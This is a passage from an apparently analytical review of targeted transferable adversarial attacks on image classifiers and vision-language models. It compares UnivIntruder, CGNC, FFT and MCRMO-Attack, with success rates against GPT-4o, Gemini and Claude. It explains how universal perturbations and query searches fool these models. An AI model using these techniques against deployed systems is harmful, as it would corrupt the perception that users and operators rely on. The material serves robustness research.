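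*Logit Margin Matters* (2023) studies the margin between the target's logit and those of other classes. On 50 adversarial images computed with a ResNet-50, cross-entropy increased this margin quickly at first, but the margin then levelled off. With the Logit loss, the margin kept growing and the images transferred much better to VGG-16, although the logits of other classes also rose. The paper proposes dividing all logits by a temperature before computing cross-entropy. With only one other class and a margin of 10, the target's probability is 0.99995, so increasing the margin further barely reduces cross-entropy. Dividing the logits by 5 reduces the margin to 2 and the probability to 0.88, so increasing the margin still reduces the loss noticeably.

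UnivIntruder may benefit from the same remedy, because its loss, as printed, omits CLIP's scale factor. Omitting it is equivalent to using a temperature of up to 100, so the loss can never saturate. This could be one reason the attack succeeds, though Xu and colleagues don't present it as one.

The right correction isn't obvious in advance, which is a practical problem for an attacker who can't test on the victim. *Improving Transferable Targeted Adversarial Attack via Normalized Logit Calibration* (2024), a follow-up by the same team, notes that which of the team's earlier corrections works best depends on the surrogate, and proposes a normalised version to avoid the choice.

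*Enhancing the Self-Universality for Transferable Targeted Attacks* (2022) uses a method called self-universality (SU), which treats different regions of one photograph as if they were different images. At each step the surrogate processes the whole photograph and a crop, and the loss rewards cosine similarity between their features. The motivation is that perturbations which work on many images also tend to transfer better between models. Park and colleagues found the opposite for their universal patterns, so whether this holds probably depends on how the attacker computes the perturbation. SU adds little to the Logit loss, apparently because the logit can grow without limit and dominate the sum, while cosine similarity is bounded.

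Feature fine-tuning (FFT) takes a finished adversarial image and runs a few more steps on the surrogate's internal features, strengthening those that favour the target and weakening those that favour the original class. Zeng, Chen and Peng (2024), in *Enhancing targeted transferability via feature space fine-tuning*, computed perturbations with a ResNet-50. With 200 steps of cross-entropy, 44.9% transferred to DenseNet-121 and 30.5% to VGG-16. With 160 steps of cross-entropy followed by 10 of fine-tuning, the rates rose to 60.4% and 49.3%. Zeng, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, later observed that fine-tuning tends to move around the edge of a flat region of the loss, so they averaged the images produced during fine-tuning to get closer to the centre.

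### The "everywhere" attack

The surrogate and victim models may detect the target in different parts of a photograph. Zeng, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Everywhere Attack*, therefore try to place the target in many parts at once. They divide the photograph into 16 blocks and choose nine at random at each step. Each chosen block becomes a separate image, with the area outside it filled with the average colour. The attack then pushes these nine images and the full photograph towards the same target. Each step takes roughly ten times as much computation as attacking the full photograph alone.

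To check the explanation, they mapped the areas each network used to recognise the target. With VGG-16 as the surrogate, its map covered on average 38% of ResNet-50's map under plain cross-entropy and 65% with the everywhere method. This support is weaker than it seems, because the measure divides the overlap by the victim's area only, so a surrogate map that filled the whole photograph would always score 100%. Spreading the perturbation out would probably raise the score even if mismatched areas weren't why transfer fails.

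The method does improve transfer, though. The table gives targeted top-1 success in percent, without and with the everywhere method. The perturbations were computed on a ResNet-50 at 16/255 with random target classes. Swin is a type of vision transformer.

| Attack | DenseNet-121 | VGG-16 | Inception-v3 | Swin | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 44.9 → 62.3 | 30.5 → 52.2 | 3.9 → 14.1 | 5.2 → 19.0 | 21.1 → 36.8 |
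| Logit | 70.0 → 78.5 | 61.9 → 69.3 | 9.1 → 22.3 | 13.4 → 28.8 | 38.6 → 49.7 |
| Logit Margin | 70.8 → 80.8 | 61.2 → 69.4 | 10.9 → 21.7 | 16.5 → 33.1 | 39.9 → 51.3 |
| SU | 72.5 → 79.2 | 63.9 → 67.4 | 11.1 → 21.9 | 21.3 → 34.2 | 42.2 → 50.7 |
| Clean feature mixup | 83.3 → 87.7 | 77.2 → 81.9 | 41.4 → 55.3 | 41.5 → 54.2 | 60.9 → 69.8 |

Clean feature mixup (2023) is much stronger than the others. While computing the perturbation, it mixes features from other clean images into the surrogate's layers, so the target's features must be strong enough to outweigh them. *Improving Transferable Targeted Attacks with Feature Tuning Mixup* (2024) extends the idea by adding feature disturbances learned during the attack.

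Zeng, Cui and colleagues also tested an attack that raises the target class and suppresses other high-confidence classes. It is the closest label-based counterpart to negative concepts, but its average of 40.9% is only 2.3 points above Logit, while negatives added about 50 to 60 points in UnivIntruder on ImageNet. The settings differ a lot, but the classifier's training plausibly explains part of the gap. An ImageNet classifier has learned to separate "hen" from "rooster", so raising its "hen" logit already favours features that distinguish the two. CLIP's text embeddings for the two words are presumably close together, so the attacker has to supply the contrast through negative concepts.

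Gradient attacks can also compete with trained generators. In a test with ten target classes and a ResNet-50 surrogate, the generators TTP and C-GSP averaged 59.8% and 47.3%. Two gradient attacks combined with the everywhere method, Logit and clean feature mixup, reached 53.9% and 75.5%. *Enhancing Transferability of Targeted Adversarial Examples* (Peng, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports that even simple image scaling makes gradient attacks comparable to generators trained on large amounts of data.

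### Universal patterns from labels or training data

All of these attacks compute a new perturbation for each photograph. Label-based universal attacks are closer to UnivIntruder. Xu and colleagues took their universal step from one of them, a simple iterative method that Hirano and Takemoto published in 2020. It goes through a set of images and adds a small targeted gradient step to a perturbation shared by all of them whenever the classifier doesn't yet output the target class. The attacker needs the images and the classifier's gradients, but no text.

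An attacker can also compute a pattern without any photographs. Zeng, Cui and colleagues ran a targeted attack on a plain grey image and added the resulting pattern to 1,000 photographs. Averaged over 100 target classes at 16/255, patterns computed with the Logit loss succeeded on 64.9% of photographs for VGG-16, but only 20.7% for ResNet-50 and 3.6% for Inception-v3. The everywhere method raised these rates to 70.5%, 25.1% and 5.0%. The researchers apparently tested each pattern on the network it came from, so the rates don't measure transfer. A Logit pattern for "chickadee" contained one large bird, whereas the everywhere version contained at least four small ones.

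CleanSheet, from 2024, is a universal attack designed to transfer between models. According to Xu and colleagues, the attacker has the victim model's training data, uses it to train several classifiers of different designs, and searches for one pattern that works on all of them. These classifiers are light convolutional networks, because training transformers would take too much computation. CleanSheet is the only rival method in their comparison that also has to use a single fixed pattern for every photograph.

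None of these attacks sends queries to the victim, but they differ in what else the attacker needs.

| Attack | Surrogate | Data needed | Work for each new image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit, Logit Margin, SU, FFT, everywhere | Classifier with the victim's classes | Only the image itself | Usually hundreds of gradient steps |
| CGNC | Classifier with the victim's classes, plus CLIP's text encoder | A large set of training images | One pass through the generator |
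| Hirano and Takemoto | Classifier with the victim's classes | A set of images | One addition |
| CleanSheet | Several classifiers that the attacker trains | The victim's training data | One addition |
| UnivIntruder | CLIP | Public labelled images and the victim's class names | One addition |

SU takes 2.3 seconds, apparently per image, so perturbing 1,000 photographs would take about 38 minutes. A fixed pattern takes longer to compute but almost no time to reuse. UnivIntruder processes 320,000 perturbed photographs during training, the same number that Logit processes when it runs for 200 steps on each of 1,600 images. This comparison ignores differences in model size and the clean images that UnivIntruder also embeds, but it suggests that a universal pattern requires less computation beyond roughly 1,600 images.

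### UnivIntruder's comparison on ImageNet

Xu and colleagues compared UnivIntruder with six of these attacks, all with "hen" as the target. The baselines used a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, except CleanSheet, which used its own set of classifiers. Xu and colleagues also reran three of them with CLIP as the surrogate, treating it as a zero-shot classifier. The table shows top-1 targeted success in percent, first at 32/255 and then at 16/255, for UnivIntruder and the three strongest baselines.

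| Victims | UnivIntruder (CLIP) | CGNC (ResNet-50) | FFT (ResNet-50) | CleanSheet | CGNC (CLIP) | FFT (CLIP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 77.2 → 35.0 | 80.9 → 39.1 | 82.2 → 26.1 | 63.0 → 13.6 | 22.1 → 2.8 | 9.1 → 3.4 |
| VGG | 65.8 → 30.6 | 80.8 → 42.8 | 78.6 → 19.3 | 66.8 → 12.4 | 33.9 → 5.6 | 1.6 → 2.0 |
| MobileNet | 85.1 → 49.4 | 85.0 → 41.0 | 83.3 → 14.8 | 65.2 → 9.2 | 14.3 → 2.3 | 12.2 → 5.8 |
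| ShuffleNet | 75.4 → 32.9 | 56.9 → 11.8 | 58.4 → 4.6 | 52.4 → 6.6 | 10.5 → 1.8 | 9.3 → 5.9 |
| DenseNet | 80.1 → 38.1 | 88.4 → 50.7 | 94.5 → 39.3 | 70.4 → 21.9 | 45.3 → 5.9 | 11.0 → 3.7 |
| ViT | 63.4 → 14.1 | 27.5 → 3.7 | 26.5 → 1.8 | 24.7 → 4.0 | 60.7 → 7.0 | 23.6 → 5.5 |
| Swin | 40.8 → 12.7 | 49.1 → 10.1 | 33.9 → 9.5 | 27.6 → 7.4 | 10.7 → 1.6 | 11.7 → 1.7 |
| Average | 69.7 → 30.4 | 66.9 → 28.5 | 65.3 → 16.5 | 52.9 → 10.7 | 28.2 → 3.8 | 11.2 → 4.0 |

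With an ImageNet classifier as the surrogate, CGNC comes within three points of UnivIntruder at 32/255 and within two at 16/255. UnivIntruder's lead at 32/255 comes entirely from ViTs. Without ViT victims, CGNC averages 73.5%, FFT 71.8% and UnivIntruder 70.7%. UnivIntruder's surrogate is itself a ViT, and CGNC reaches 60.7% on ViTs when it also uses CLIP. Most of UnivIntruder's advantage over CGNC on ViTs at 32/255 may therefore come from its surrogate's architecture, and little from its use of text.

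At 16/255, CGNC still has the highest success rate on ResNet, VGG and DenseNet, and UnivIntruder has the highest on the other four families. Halving the budget cuts FFT's success rate by about three quarters, and those of CGNC and UnivIntruder by a little over half. The smaller budget matters more for comparing published methods, because the papers on CGNC and the everywhere attack use it as their standard setting.

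UnivIntruder looks better by other measures. Its average top-5 success is 95.5% at 32/255 and 68.0% at 16/255, compared with 83.9% and 56.9% for CGNC. It also does well when Xu and colleagues limit the total change to the image instead of the change to each pixel. They set this total, the square root of the summed squared changes, at 20. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, this is a typical change of about 13/255, but the attack may change some pixels much more than others. Under this limit, average top-1 success is 46.1% for UnivIntruder, 34.9% for CGNC and 23.2% for FFT. The limit may suit CGNC less well because CGNC's output layer enforces a limit on each pixel.

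CleanSheet is the closest comparison to UnivIntruder because both attacks add one fixed pattern to every image. UnivIntruder leads by about 17 points at 32/255 and 20 points at 16/255, even though its attacker has no access to the victim's training data. UnivIntruder also beats or roughly matches CGNC and FFT with one pattern, which is impressive because they can adapt the perturbation to each photograph.

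The gaps are largest when the competing attacks have to use CLIP. At 32/255, CGNC falls to 28.2% and FFT to 11.2%, while Logit Margin falls from an average of 40.6% with ResNet-50 to 9.4%. At 16/255, none of the three exceeds 5.5%. So text guidance helps most when the attacker has no classifier trained on the victim's data, and otherwise adds little to average top-1 success.

However, that situation is somewhat artificial for ImageNet, because anyone can download an ImageNet classifier. It is more realistic for a company's private classifier, but then the attacker may not know the class names either, and UnivIntruder needs them for its negative concepts. In the ImageNet comparison, knowing the class names gives UnivIntruder no special advantage, because an ImageNet classifier already has one output per class and a zero-shot CLIP classifier needs the names too.

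### Were the rivals at full strength?

Xu and colleagues proposed UnivIntruder and also ran the competing attacks. They have published their code and the ImageNet patterns for both budgets, so other researchers can check UnivIntruder's results in the table directly. Results from other papers provide a partial check on the baselines, and some are far higher than those Xu and colleagues report.

In tests by Xu and colleagues, Logit reached 17.0% on DenseNets and 3.9% on VGG networks with a budget of 16/255 and a ResNet-50 surrogate. Zeng, Cui and colleagues report 70.0% on DenseNet-121 and 61.9% on VGG-16 with the same budget and type of surrogate. The two teams used different target classes, photographs and victim models. A difficult target class alone probably doesn't explain the gap, because Logit still reached 51.6% and 38.6% when Zeng, Cui and colleagues chose the least likely class for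 each photograph.

CGNC also scored lower in Xu and colleagues' tests than in its original paper. With a ResNet-152 surrogate, Fang, Kong and colleagues report 91.1% on DenseNet-121 and 68.1% on VGG-16 for fine-tuned generators. Xu and colleagues fine-tuned the published generator for five epochs towards "hen" and measured 50.7% on DenseNets and 42.8% on VGG networks. The surrogates differ, and the original figures are averages over eight other tests, one per target class. Five epochs may also have been too few if the published generator had learned other targets with another surrogate.

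Xu and colleagues aren't alone in reporting low baseline scores, however. Fang, Kong and colleagues got only 12.7% with Logit on DenseNet-121 and 9.2% on VGG-16, despite 95.7% on the surrogate. Published success rates for the same attack therefore differ by a factor of five or more, so a lead of two or three points means little. Zhao and colleagues had already shown how much the number of steps matters.

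The baselines' scores in the ResNet row are also unexpectedly low. UnivIntruder's 77.2% is an average over six networks, including ResNet-50, the baselines' surrogate. Gradient attacks usually reach their target almost every time on the surrogate itself, so ResNet-50 alone should add about 16 points to a baseline's average. But at 16/255, Logit scored 7.7%, Logit Margin 7.2% and SU 8.9%. Perhaps Xu and colleagues left ResNet-50 out of the baselines' average or used a surrogate with different weights. Otherwise, these attacks often failed even on the model whose gradients they used.

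The comparison also leaves out clean feature mixup, the strongest gradient attack in the tests by Zeng, Cui and colleagues. At 16/255, it reached 41.5% success on Swin, compared with 12.7% for UnivIntruder, though again with different targets and images. Surrogates other than CLIP can also improve attacks on transformers. When Zeng, Cui and colleagues used a ResNet-50 with slight adversarial training, which trains a network on perturbed images, Logit's success on Swin rose from 13.4% to 23.2%. So an attacker with an ImageNet classifier doesn't need text to fool transformers, although success depends heavily on the choice of attack and surrogate.

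The results with CLIP are also hard to interpret, because the rival methods weren't designed for it. The Logit loss can raise the target's score without limit on an ordinary classifier, but the score on a zero-shot CLIP classifier is a cosine similarity times a fixed factor, so it has a maximum, and the loss reduces to maximising that similarity. FFT and Logit Margin also optimise each photograph separately, while UnivIntruder averages over many photographs and distorts them strongly.

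This averaging may be an advantage when the surrogate is CLIP. Even without negative concepts, UnivIntruder reached 20.4% on ResNets at 32/255, compared with 7.6% for Logit Margin with CLIP. A perturbation made for one photograph can exploit features that affect only CLIP's output for that photograph, whereas a universal pattern can't. This explanation doesn't depend on text, so a useful baseline would be an ordinary universal attack on the zero-shot CLIP classifier with the same distortions. Another useful baseline would be to label public photographs with CLIP, train an ordinary classifier on them, and run FFT or CGNC on that classifier. The comparison includes neither, so it doesn't show how well a label-based attack could do with CLIP.

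The comparison uses only one target class. UnivIntruder's average success at 32/255 falls from 69.7% for "hen" to 23.0% for "Labrador retriever", a far larger difference than its lead over CGNC. The rival attacks may do better on some of these targets and worse on others, so results for one class can't establish which attack is better on average. A different target probably wouldn't close the large gap between UnivIntruder and the rivals that use CLIP, however.

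### Visibility at equal budgets

Perturbations with the same pixel budget can differ in visibility. Xu and colleagues showed ten volunteers 100 images with random target classes and budgets from 8/255 to 32/255. Even at the largest budget, the volunteers' ability to recognise the original object fell by less than ten percent, so they could usually still identify it when they could see the pattern. The study didn't include the rival attacks, and the volunteers knew the field, so they may have noticed patterns that others would miss.

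To compare the attacks, Xu and colleagues used two automatic measures at 16/255. One is the peak signal-to-noise ratio, or PSNR, which depends on the average squared change in pixel values:

$$\mathrm{PSNR}=10\log_{10}\frac{255^2}{\text{mean squared change}} .$$

A higher PSNR means a smaller change. If every pixel moves by the full 16, the PSNR is 24 decibels, and doubling the budget to 32 lowers it to 18. An attack can therefore score above these values only by leaving part of its budget unused. The other measure, structural similarity (SSIM), compares brightness, contrast and structure in small areas of the two images.

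UnivIntruder ranked third of seven attacks on PSNR and fourth on SSIM. CGNC ranked first on both, probably because it smooths its perturbations, as Xu and colleagues suggest. At 16/255, an attacker with an ImageNet classifier can therefore use CGNC to get nearly the same average top-1 success as UnivIntruder with a less visible perturbation. Neither measure reflects what the pattern depicts, so a faint outline of a bird could be more noticeable than random texture with the same score.

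### Starting a query attack from the pattern

Starting the sign-flipping search described earlier from UnivIntruder's pattern at 16/255 cut the average number of queries from 10,522 to 2,350. Half of the images needed at most 12 queries, so the other half must have needed about 4,700 on average. A limit of a few hundred queries would block many of the searches in this harder half but would do little against the easier half.

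The fast half of the searches is less surprising given how well the pattern works on its own. At this budget, it already moves 35.0% of images into the target class on ResNets, so perhaps a third of the searches needed almost no further changes. Xu and colleagues compared the pattern only with the search's usual starting point. An attacker with an ImageNet classifier could instead start from a CGNC perturbation, which succeeded on 39.1% of images on ResNets at the same budget. This might save just as many queries.

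## Which targets words can specify, and when images work better

Most of UnivIntruder's published results use a single target per dataset ("ship" for CIFAR-10, "bicycle" for CIFAR-100 and "hen" for ImageNet). Xu and colleagues also repeated the attack with other targets at the same budget of 32/255. The choice made little difference on CIFAR-10, where five other targets averaged between 90% ("dog") and 98% ("truck"). They tried five targets each on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, and on both datasets one target did far worse than the rest.

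The table gives targeted success in percent, averaged over five families of convolutional networks and two families of transformers (ViT and Swin).

| Dataset | Target | Convolutional, top-1 | Transformers, top-1 | All seven, top-1 | All seven, top-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | Bicycle | 92.3 | 96.8 | 93.6 | – |
| | Tiger | 86.6 | 95.2 | 89.1 | – |
| | Motorcycle | 84.5 | 91.4 | 86.5 | – |
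| | Cup | 71.3 | 97.1 | 78.7 | – |
| | Road | 20.7 | 90.1 | 40.5 | – |
| ImageNet | Hen | 76.7 | 52.1 | 69.7 | 95.5 |
| | Sombrero | 75.7 | 52.4 | 69.1 | 89.9 |
| | Jeans | 73.0 | 52.1 | 67.0 | 87.1 |
| | Amphibious vehicle | 72.7 | 43.6 | 64.4 | 88.5 |
| | Labrador retriever | 24.8 | 18.5 | 23.0 | 63.4 |

The ImageNet targets (classes 8, 208, 408, 608 and 808) and the CIFAR-100 targets are evenly spaced, so Xu and colleagues apparently didn't pick them based on their results. But five ImageNet classes are too few to show much about the other 995. If one class in a random five is hard, the share of all classes that are hard could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 70%.

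### Why "road" and "Labrador retriever" do badly

Xu and colleagues, crediting the CGNC paper, suggest that classifiers recognise some classes by colour or other coarse features, which a perturbation can't easily reproduce. The perturbation budget makes this plausible. At 32/255, a grass-green pixel with red, green and blue values of 60, 160 and 60 can become 92, 128 and 92, which is duller but still green. The same budget can change the contrast between two neighbouring pixels by 64, which is enough to draw feathers or stripes. If a network identifies roads mainly by a large grey area, a faint pattern can't make it classify a meadow as a road.

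The target "road" succeeds on 93.1% of images on ViT and 87.1% on Swin, but on only 15% to 27% on the convolutional networks, depending on the family. The average of 40.5% is therefore not representative of any victim model. If a perturbation within the budget couldn't reproduce the features of a road, that could explain the low rates on the convolutional networks, but the attack should then have failed on the transformers as well.

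The split between transformers and convolutional networks on CIFAR probably has more to do with the victims' training than with the ViT architecture that the transformers share with the surrogate. On ImageNet, the transformers were harder to fool than the convolutional networks for all five targets. For the CIFAR datasets, Xu and colleagues took transformers that others had pretrained on larger datasets and fine-tuned them for seven epochs. They downloaded the convolutional networks, which had apparently been trained on CIFAR alone. A network trained only on CIFAR's small photographs of roads might well rely on a grey patch, while one with broader training may use features closer to CLIP's. "Cup" shows a milder version of the same split. Fine-tuning a broadly pretrained ResNet on CIFAR-100 and attacking it with the existing "road" pattern would help test this explanation.

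"Labrador retriever", by contrast, does badly on every family, and its best result is 38.8%, on ResNets. The reason may be that Labradors have an unusual number of lookalikes. ImageNet includes more than a hundred dog breeds, so a pattern can make a photograph look very much like a dog and still produce the wrong label. Xu and colleagues mention similar labels as a reason for ImageNet's lower top-1 success in general, but they don't apply the point to Labradors. Colour isn't an obvious explanation, since Labradors can be yellow, black or brown.

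The top-5 figures give this explanation some support. Counting the top five labels instead of only the first adds 40 points for Labradors and 20 to 26 points for the other four targets, so near misses are more common for Labradors. A few close neighbours clearly aren't enough to stop the attack, though perhaps dozens are. "Hen" has the highest success on ImageNet despite competing with "rooster" and "partridge", and "bicycle" has the highest on CIFAR-100 despite competing with "motorcycle".

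If UnivIntruder's loss really has no scale factor, it pushes almost equally against all 999 other class names, which may make targets with many similar classes even harder to hit. Dog breeds make up roughly a tenth of the list, so when the target is a breed, only about a tenth of the push would be against other breeds. The rest would be against classes such as trucks and mushrooms, which are unlikely to be confused with the target. If similar classes are the problem, adding CLIP's scale factor should help "Labrador retriever" much more than "sombrero", because it would concentrate the push on the nearest breeds.

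Simpler tests could separate the two explanations without a new pattern. If neighbouring classes cause the failures, the labels of the failed images should mostly be other dogs. Another test is to delete the other breeds from the classifier's outputs and count again. For colour, one could convert clean photographs to greyscale and record which classes the victim stops recognising, since those should also be the classes that the attack can't reach. Results for all 1,000 targets would allow a proper comparison of both predictions.

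### A name or sixteen photographs

An attacker who has photographs of the target can use them instead of its name by replacing the text embedding in UnivIntruder's loss with an image embedding. Xu and colleagues tried this with 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 photographs per class and tested the resulting patterns on ResNet-50 classifiers. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, names worked about as well as 16 photographs per class, or better.

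It may seem odd that one word can match 16 pictures. But a photograph of a hen also contains a particular yard, a camera angle and a time of day, and its embedding includes all of them. Suppose the embedding is the sum of a part $c$ that all hen photographs share and an incidental part $b$ that differs from one to the next. If the incidental parts have equal length and are at right angles to $c$ and to each other, the average of $n$ photographs has the following similarity to the shared part:

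$$\cos(\text{average},\,c)=\frac{\|c\|}{\sqrt{\|c\|^2+\|b\|^2/n}} .$$

With invented lengths of 0.6 for $c$ and 0.8 for $b$, the similarity is 0.60 for one photograph, 0.83 for an average of four and 0.95 for an average of sixteen. A name doesn't include the yard or the camera angle to begin with, because CLIP learned it from the captions of many pictures that had little in common except the hen. Averaging works less well on real photographs, which can share a background. Hens tend to stand on grass, for example, and averaging doesn't remove the grass if most of the pictures include it.

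The photographs also had an advantage that a real attacker might lack, because Xu and colleagues drew them from the target dataset's training images, which their attacker isn't supposed to have. Since the loss needs the other classes too, using 16 photographs per class for ImageNet apparently requires 16,000 labelled photographs, compared with a list of 1,000 class names for text.

### Faces

The result reverses for individual people. In PubFig, a collection of photographs of 83 celebrities, the victim model has to identify the person. A single photograph per class worked better than the name, and four per class gave a success rate above 90%.

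Xu and colleagues optimised the pattern on CelebA, a public collection of more than 200,000 photographs of 10,177 people, after removing everyone who also appears in PubFig. To adapt the attack to faces, they located 68 facial landmarks in each photograph, such as points on the eyes and mouth, and warped the pattern to line up with them. The attacker therefore has to find the face before adding the pattern, and the pattern's pixel values differ between photographs. They call this an "adaptive universal" perturbation, which is fair, but the attack is easier than one that adds the same fixed pattern to every photograph.

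They attribute the failure of names to CLIP's inability to capture a person's appearance from text alone. This must be true in general, because a name has no connection with a face unless the training captions supplied one. It is less obvious for celebrities, whose names presumably appear in many captions. Running CLIP as a zero-shot classifier on PubFig would be a simple way to check. If CLIP can match the photographs to the right names, the names carry enough information and the failure has some other cause.

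One possible explanation is the choice of source labels, which UnivIntruder uses to compute its text directions. For CelebA, Xu and colleagues used the dataset's 40 attributes as labels, including gender, hairstyle, expression and accessories. The text direction therefore runs from something like "smiling" to a celebrity's name, which is hardly a change from one identity to another. Text might work better if the source photographs were labelled with people's names.

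Whatever the cause, the test suggests a rough rule that words should be enough when CLIP can recognise the class by name, and photographs should help when it can't. Satellite images and traffic signs would be good tests of this rule, because CLIP was weak on both. A company's internal product codes are an even clearer case, because CLIP can't have learned what they refer to.

### A sentence or a picture of the sentence

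When the target is a full sentence, there is a third option. The attacker can have a text-to-image model draw the sentence and then aim at the drawing. Zhao, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models*, compared this with aiming at the text directly. Their attack computes a separate perturbation for each photograph. The text version maximises the plain cosine similarity to the target sentence $t$. The picture version replaces the text embedding with the embedding of the generated picture $h(t)$:

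$$\max_{\delta}\ \mathrm{sim}\big(E_I(x+\delta),E_I(h(t))\big),$$

again within the perturbation budget. This version needs no gradients from the generator, so the attacker can use any image service. One of their targets was "A sea otter with a pearl earring".

They doubted text matching because earlier research had found that vision-language models can behave like "bags of words", registering which words occur but not how they relate. Such a model would give nearly the same embedding to "an astronaut riding a horse" and "a horse riding an astronaut". An image generator can make the same mistake, since it also has to encode the sentence, but the attacker can check the image and generate another if it is wrong.

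The next table gives their results on the surrogate models, to which the attacks had full access. Each number is the average similarity between an image and the target sentence. BLIP and BLIP-2 can write captions as well as compare images with text.

| Surrogate | Unrelated clean photograph | Picture generated from the sentence | Photograph aimed at the picture | Photograph aimed at the sentence |
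|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP (ResNet-50) | 0.094 | 0.261 | 0.239 | 0.576 |
| CLIP (ViT-B/32) | 0.142 | 0.313 | 0.302 | 0.570 |
| BLIP | 0.138 | 0.286 | 0.277 | 0.679 |
| BLIP-2 | 0.037 | 0.302 | 0.294 | 0.502 |
| ALBEF | 0.063 | 0.098 | 0.091 | 0.451 |

Aiming at the sentence gives a far higher similarity to it, but this is little evidence that the attack works better, because that similarity is what it maximises. A photograph aimed at the generated picture ends up about as close to the sentence as the picture itself, covering 80% to 97% of the distance from the clean photograph's score to the picture's. A photograph aimed at the sentence scores far higher than even a fitting picture does. It has moved into the gap between images and texts, and there is little reason to expect another model to treat that region in the same way.

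Zhao and colleagues then transferred the perturbations to larger models that answer in text, including LLaVA and MiniGPT-4. They built their strongest attack on the perturbations aimed at the picture, which suggests that these transferred better despite scoring lower on the surrogates.

That attack adds a second stage, in which the attacker queries the victim model and compares its *answer* with the target sentence. Both are text, so the comparison avoids the gap. The attacker estimates the gradient from how small random changes to the image affect the answer, so each step requires many queries and improves only that image.

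### Why the two comparisons disagree

Words worked at least as well as photographs as targets on the three standard datasets in the UnivIntruder experiments, but a picture seems to have been the better target in the experiments by Zhao and colleagues. Both findings can be right because the two attacks differ in many ways.

The biggest difference is probably the kind of text. The bag-of-words problem affects sentences but not a class name such as "hen", which has no word order. The pictures differ too, because a generated picture shows little beyond what the sentence describes, whereas a random training photograph of a hen also shows background such as the yard. One generated hen might therefore work as well as several photographs, which would be easy to test by running UnivIntruder with generated pictures.

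Negative concepts may matter nearly as much, because they keep UnivIntruder from gaining anything by moving images towards texts in general. The attack on sentences had no such protection, and UnivIntruder without negatives also transferred poorly on ImageNet. Xu and colleagues didn't test image targets without negatives. If removing them hurt image targets less than text targets, the gap would be a good explanation for both sets of results.

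Universal patterns should also limit the overshoot, since they can't exploit the quirks of a single photograph.

Finally, how much detail the target must supply depends on the victim model. An ImageNet classifier only has to rank "hen" above 999 other names, so the shared part of the hen embedding is enough. A model that writes descriptions can describe anything it detects, including details that a picture supplies but a class name doesn't, such as the background and what the hen is doing.

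### A universal pattern aimed at one photograph

In *Make Anything Match Your Target*, Lu, Yu and colleagues (2026) combined a universal pattern with an image target and tested it on closed models that describe images in text. In their method, MCRMO-Attack (renamed TarVRoM-Attack in a later version), the attacker picks a target photograph and computes one pattern, with a perturbation limit of 16/255, that should make the victim describe any image as if it were the target. The attacker computes this pattern using several public image encoders from vision-language models as surrogates.

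The method builds on FOA-Attack, which makes a separate perturbation for each photograph. FOA-Attack compares a random crop of the perturbed photograph with a random crop of the target, matching the embeddings of small patches as well as the whole. This gets noisy in the universal setting, because the photograph itself also changes from step to step. If the target shows a cat on a sofa, one crop may contain only the sofa, and the pattern spends that step learning upholstery. Lu and colleagues made three changes:

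1. They compare each perturbed photograph with four random crops of the target plus one crop around the area that gets most of the encoder's attention. Averaging four independent crops cuts the variance that cropping adds to the gradient to a quarter.
2. They give more weight to patches of the perturbed photograph that already resemble some part of the target, and encourage the rest to stay as they were.
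3. They start from a pattern that has practised on many targets. Each practice round adapts the current pattern briefly to 16 targets, then moves it a small step towards the average of the results.

The test used 100 target photographs from MSCOCO. Each perturbation was computed on 20 other photographs and added to 30 new ones. The victim model then described both the target and the perturbed image, and a language model scored how similar the descriptions were. A score above 0.3 counted as success. The table gives success rates in percent, first on the photographs used to compute the perturbation and then on new ones. "Basic universal" is FOA-Attack with a standard universal objective.

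| Attack | Target | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FOA-Attack | Image | 93.0 → 3.3 | 85.4 → 3.1 | 18.0 → 2.6 |
| Basic universal | Image | 66.7 → 38.0 | 61.3 → 36.8 | 13.8 → 8.7 |
| UnivIntruder | Text | 15.0 → 17.9 | 15.0 → 21.1 | 9.2 → 10.9 |
| MCRMO-Attack | Image | 85.5 → 61.7 | 75.5 → 56.7 | 25.0 → 15.9 |

An FOA-Attack perturbation almost always works against GPT-4o on the photograph it was made for, but almost never on a different one. The universal patterns keep most of their effect on new photographs, though none of the attacks works well against Claude.

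On GPT-4o and Gemini, both universal attacks with image targets beat UnivIntruder by a wide margin, though on Claude UnivIntruder did slightly better than the basic universal attack. Lu and colleagues attribute the image attacks' advantage to UnivIntruder's text target, which discards the details of the target photograph. That is surely part of the reason, but the test also favours images. It scores the description of a whole scene, so a text attack that makes the victim report a cat may still fail if the target was a cat asleep on a suitcase. The image attacks also use several surrogates, while UnivIntruder normally uses one. A fairer test would replace the target photograph with its caption and keep everything else the same, including the surrogates.

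They also present image targets as richer than those of X-Transfer, which they describe as limited to ten fixed texts. Huang and colleagues tested ten texts, but X-Transfer's objective accepts any text. Still, a photograph can specify things that are tedious to put into words, such as a particular room.

In the ablations, success on new photographs with GPT-4o rises from 38.0% for the basic attack to 46.7% with the random crops, 51.0% with the attention crop, 52.0% with the patch weights and 61.7% with the practised starting pattern. The patch weights raise success by only one point here and lower it by 1.7 on Claude, so they may make no difference once the crops are in place. The weighting is mild, since a patch with no resemblance to the target still gets half the maximum weight.

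Starting from a pretrained pattern has the largest effect and also saves time. Fifty passes over the 20 photographs gave 54.7% with it, compared with 52.0% for 300 passes without it. But the published algorithm draws the pretraining targets from the same pool as the targets it later attacks. If the experiments did the same, the pattern had already been trained on the test targets, and the gain for a new target could be smaller.

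More photographs would probably help. The success rate on new photographs was 9.0% when the pattern was computed from 2 photographs, 27.0% with 5, 42.3% with 10 and 61.7% with 20, and the rise hadn't levelled off. UnivIntruder uses far more data, with 5,000 batches of 64.

The victim model's descriptions often convey little of the target photograph. Lu and colleagues assigned three keywords to each target and checked the descriptions for them. On new photographs, GPT-4o mentioned at least one keyword for 52.0% of the images, at least two for 34.5%, and all three for only 9.9%. Since 61.7% of the images counted as successes, at least 9.7% must have passed without a single keyword. The average similarity score was 0.27, so even the successful images can't have averaged more than about 0.44.

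## Effects on systems that answer in sentences or search results

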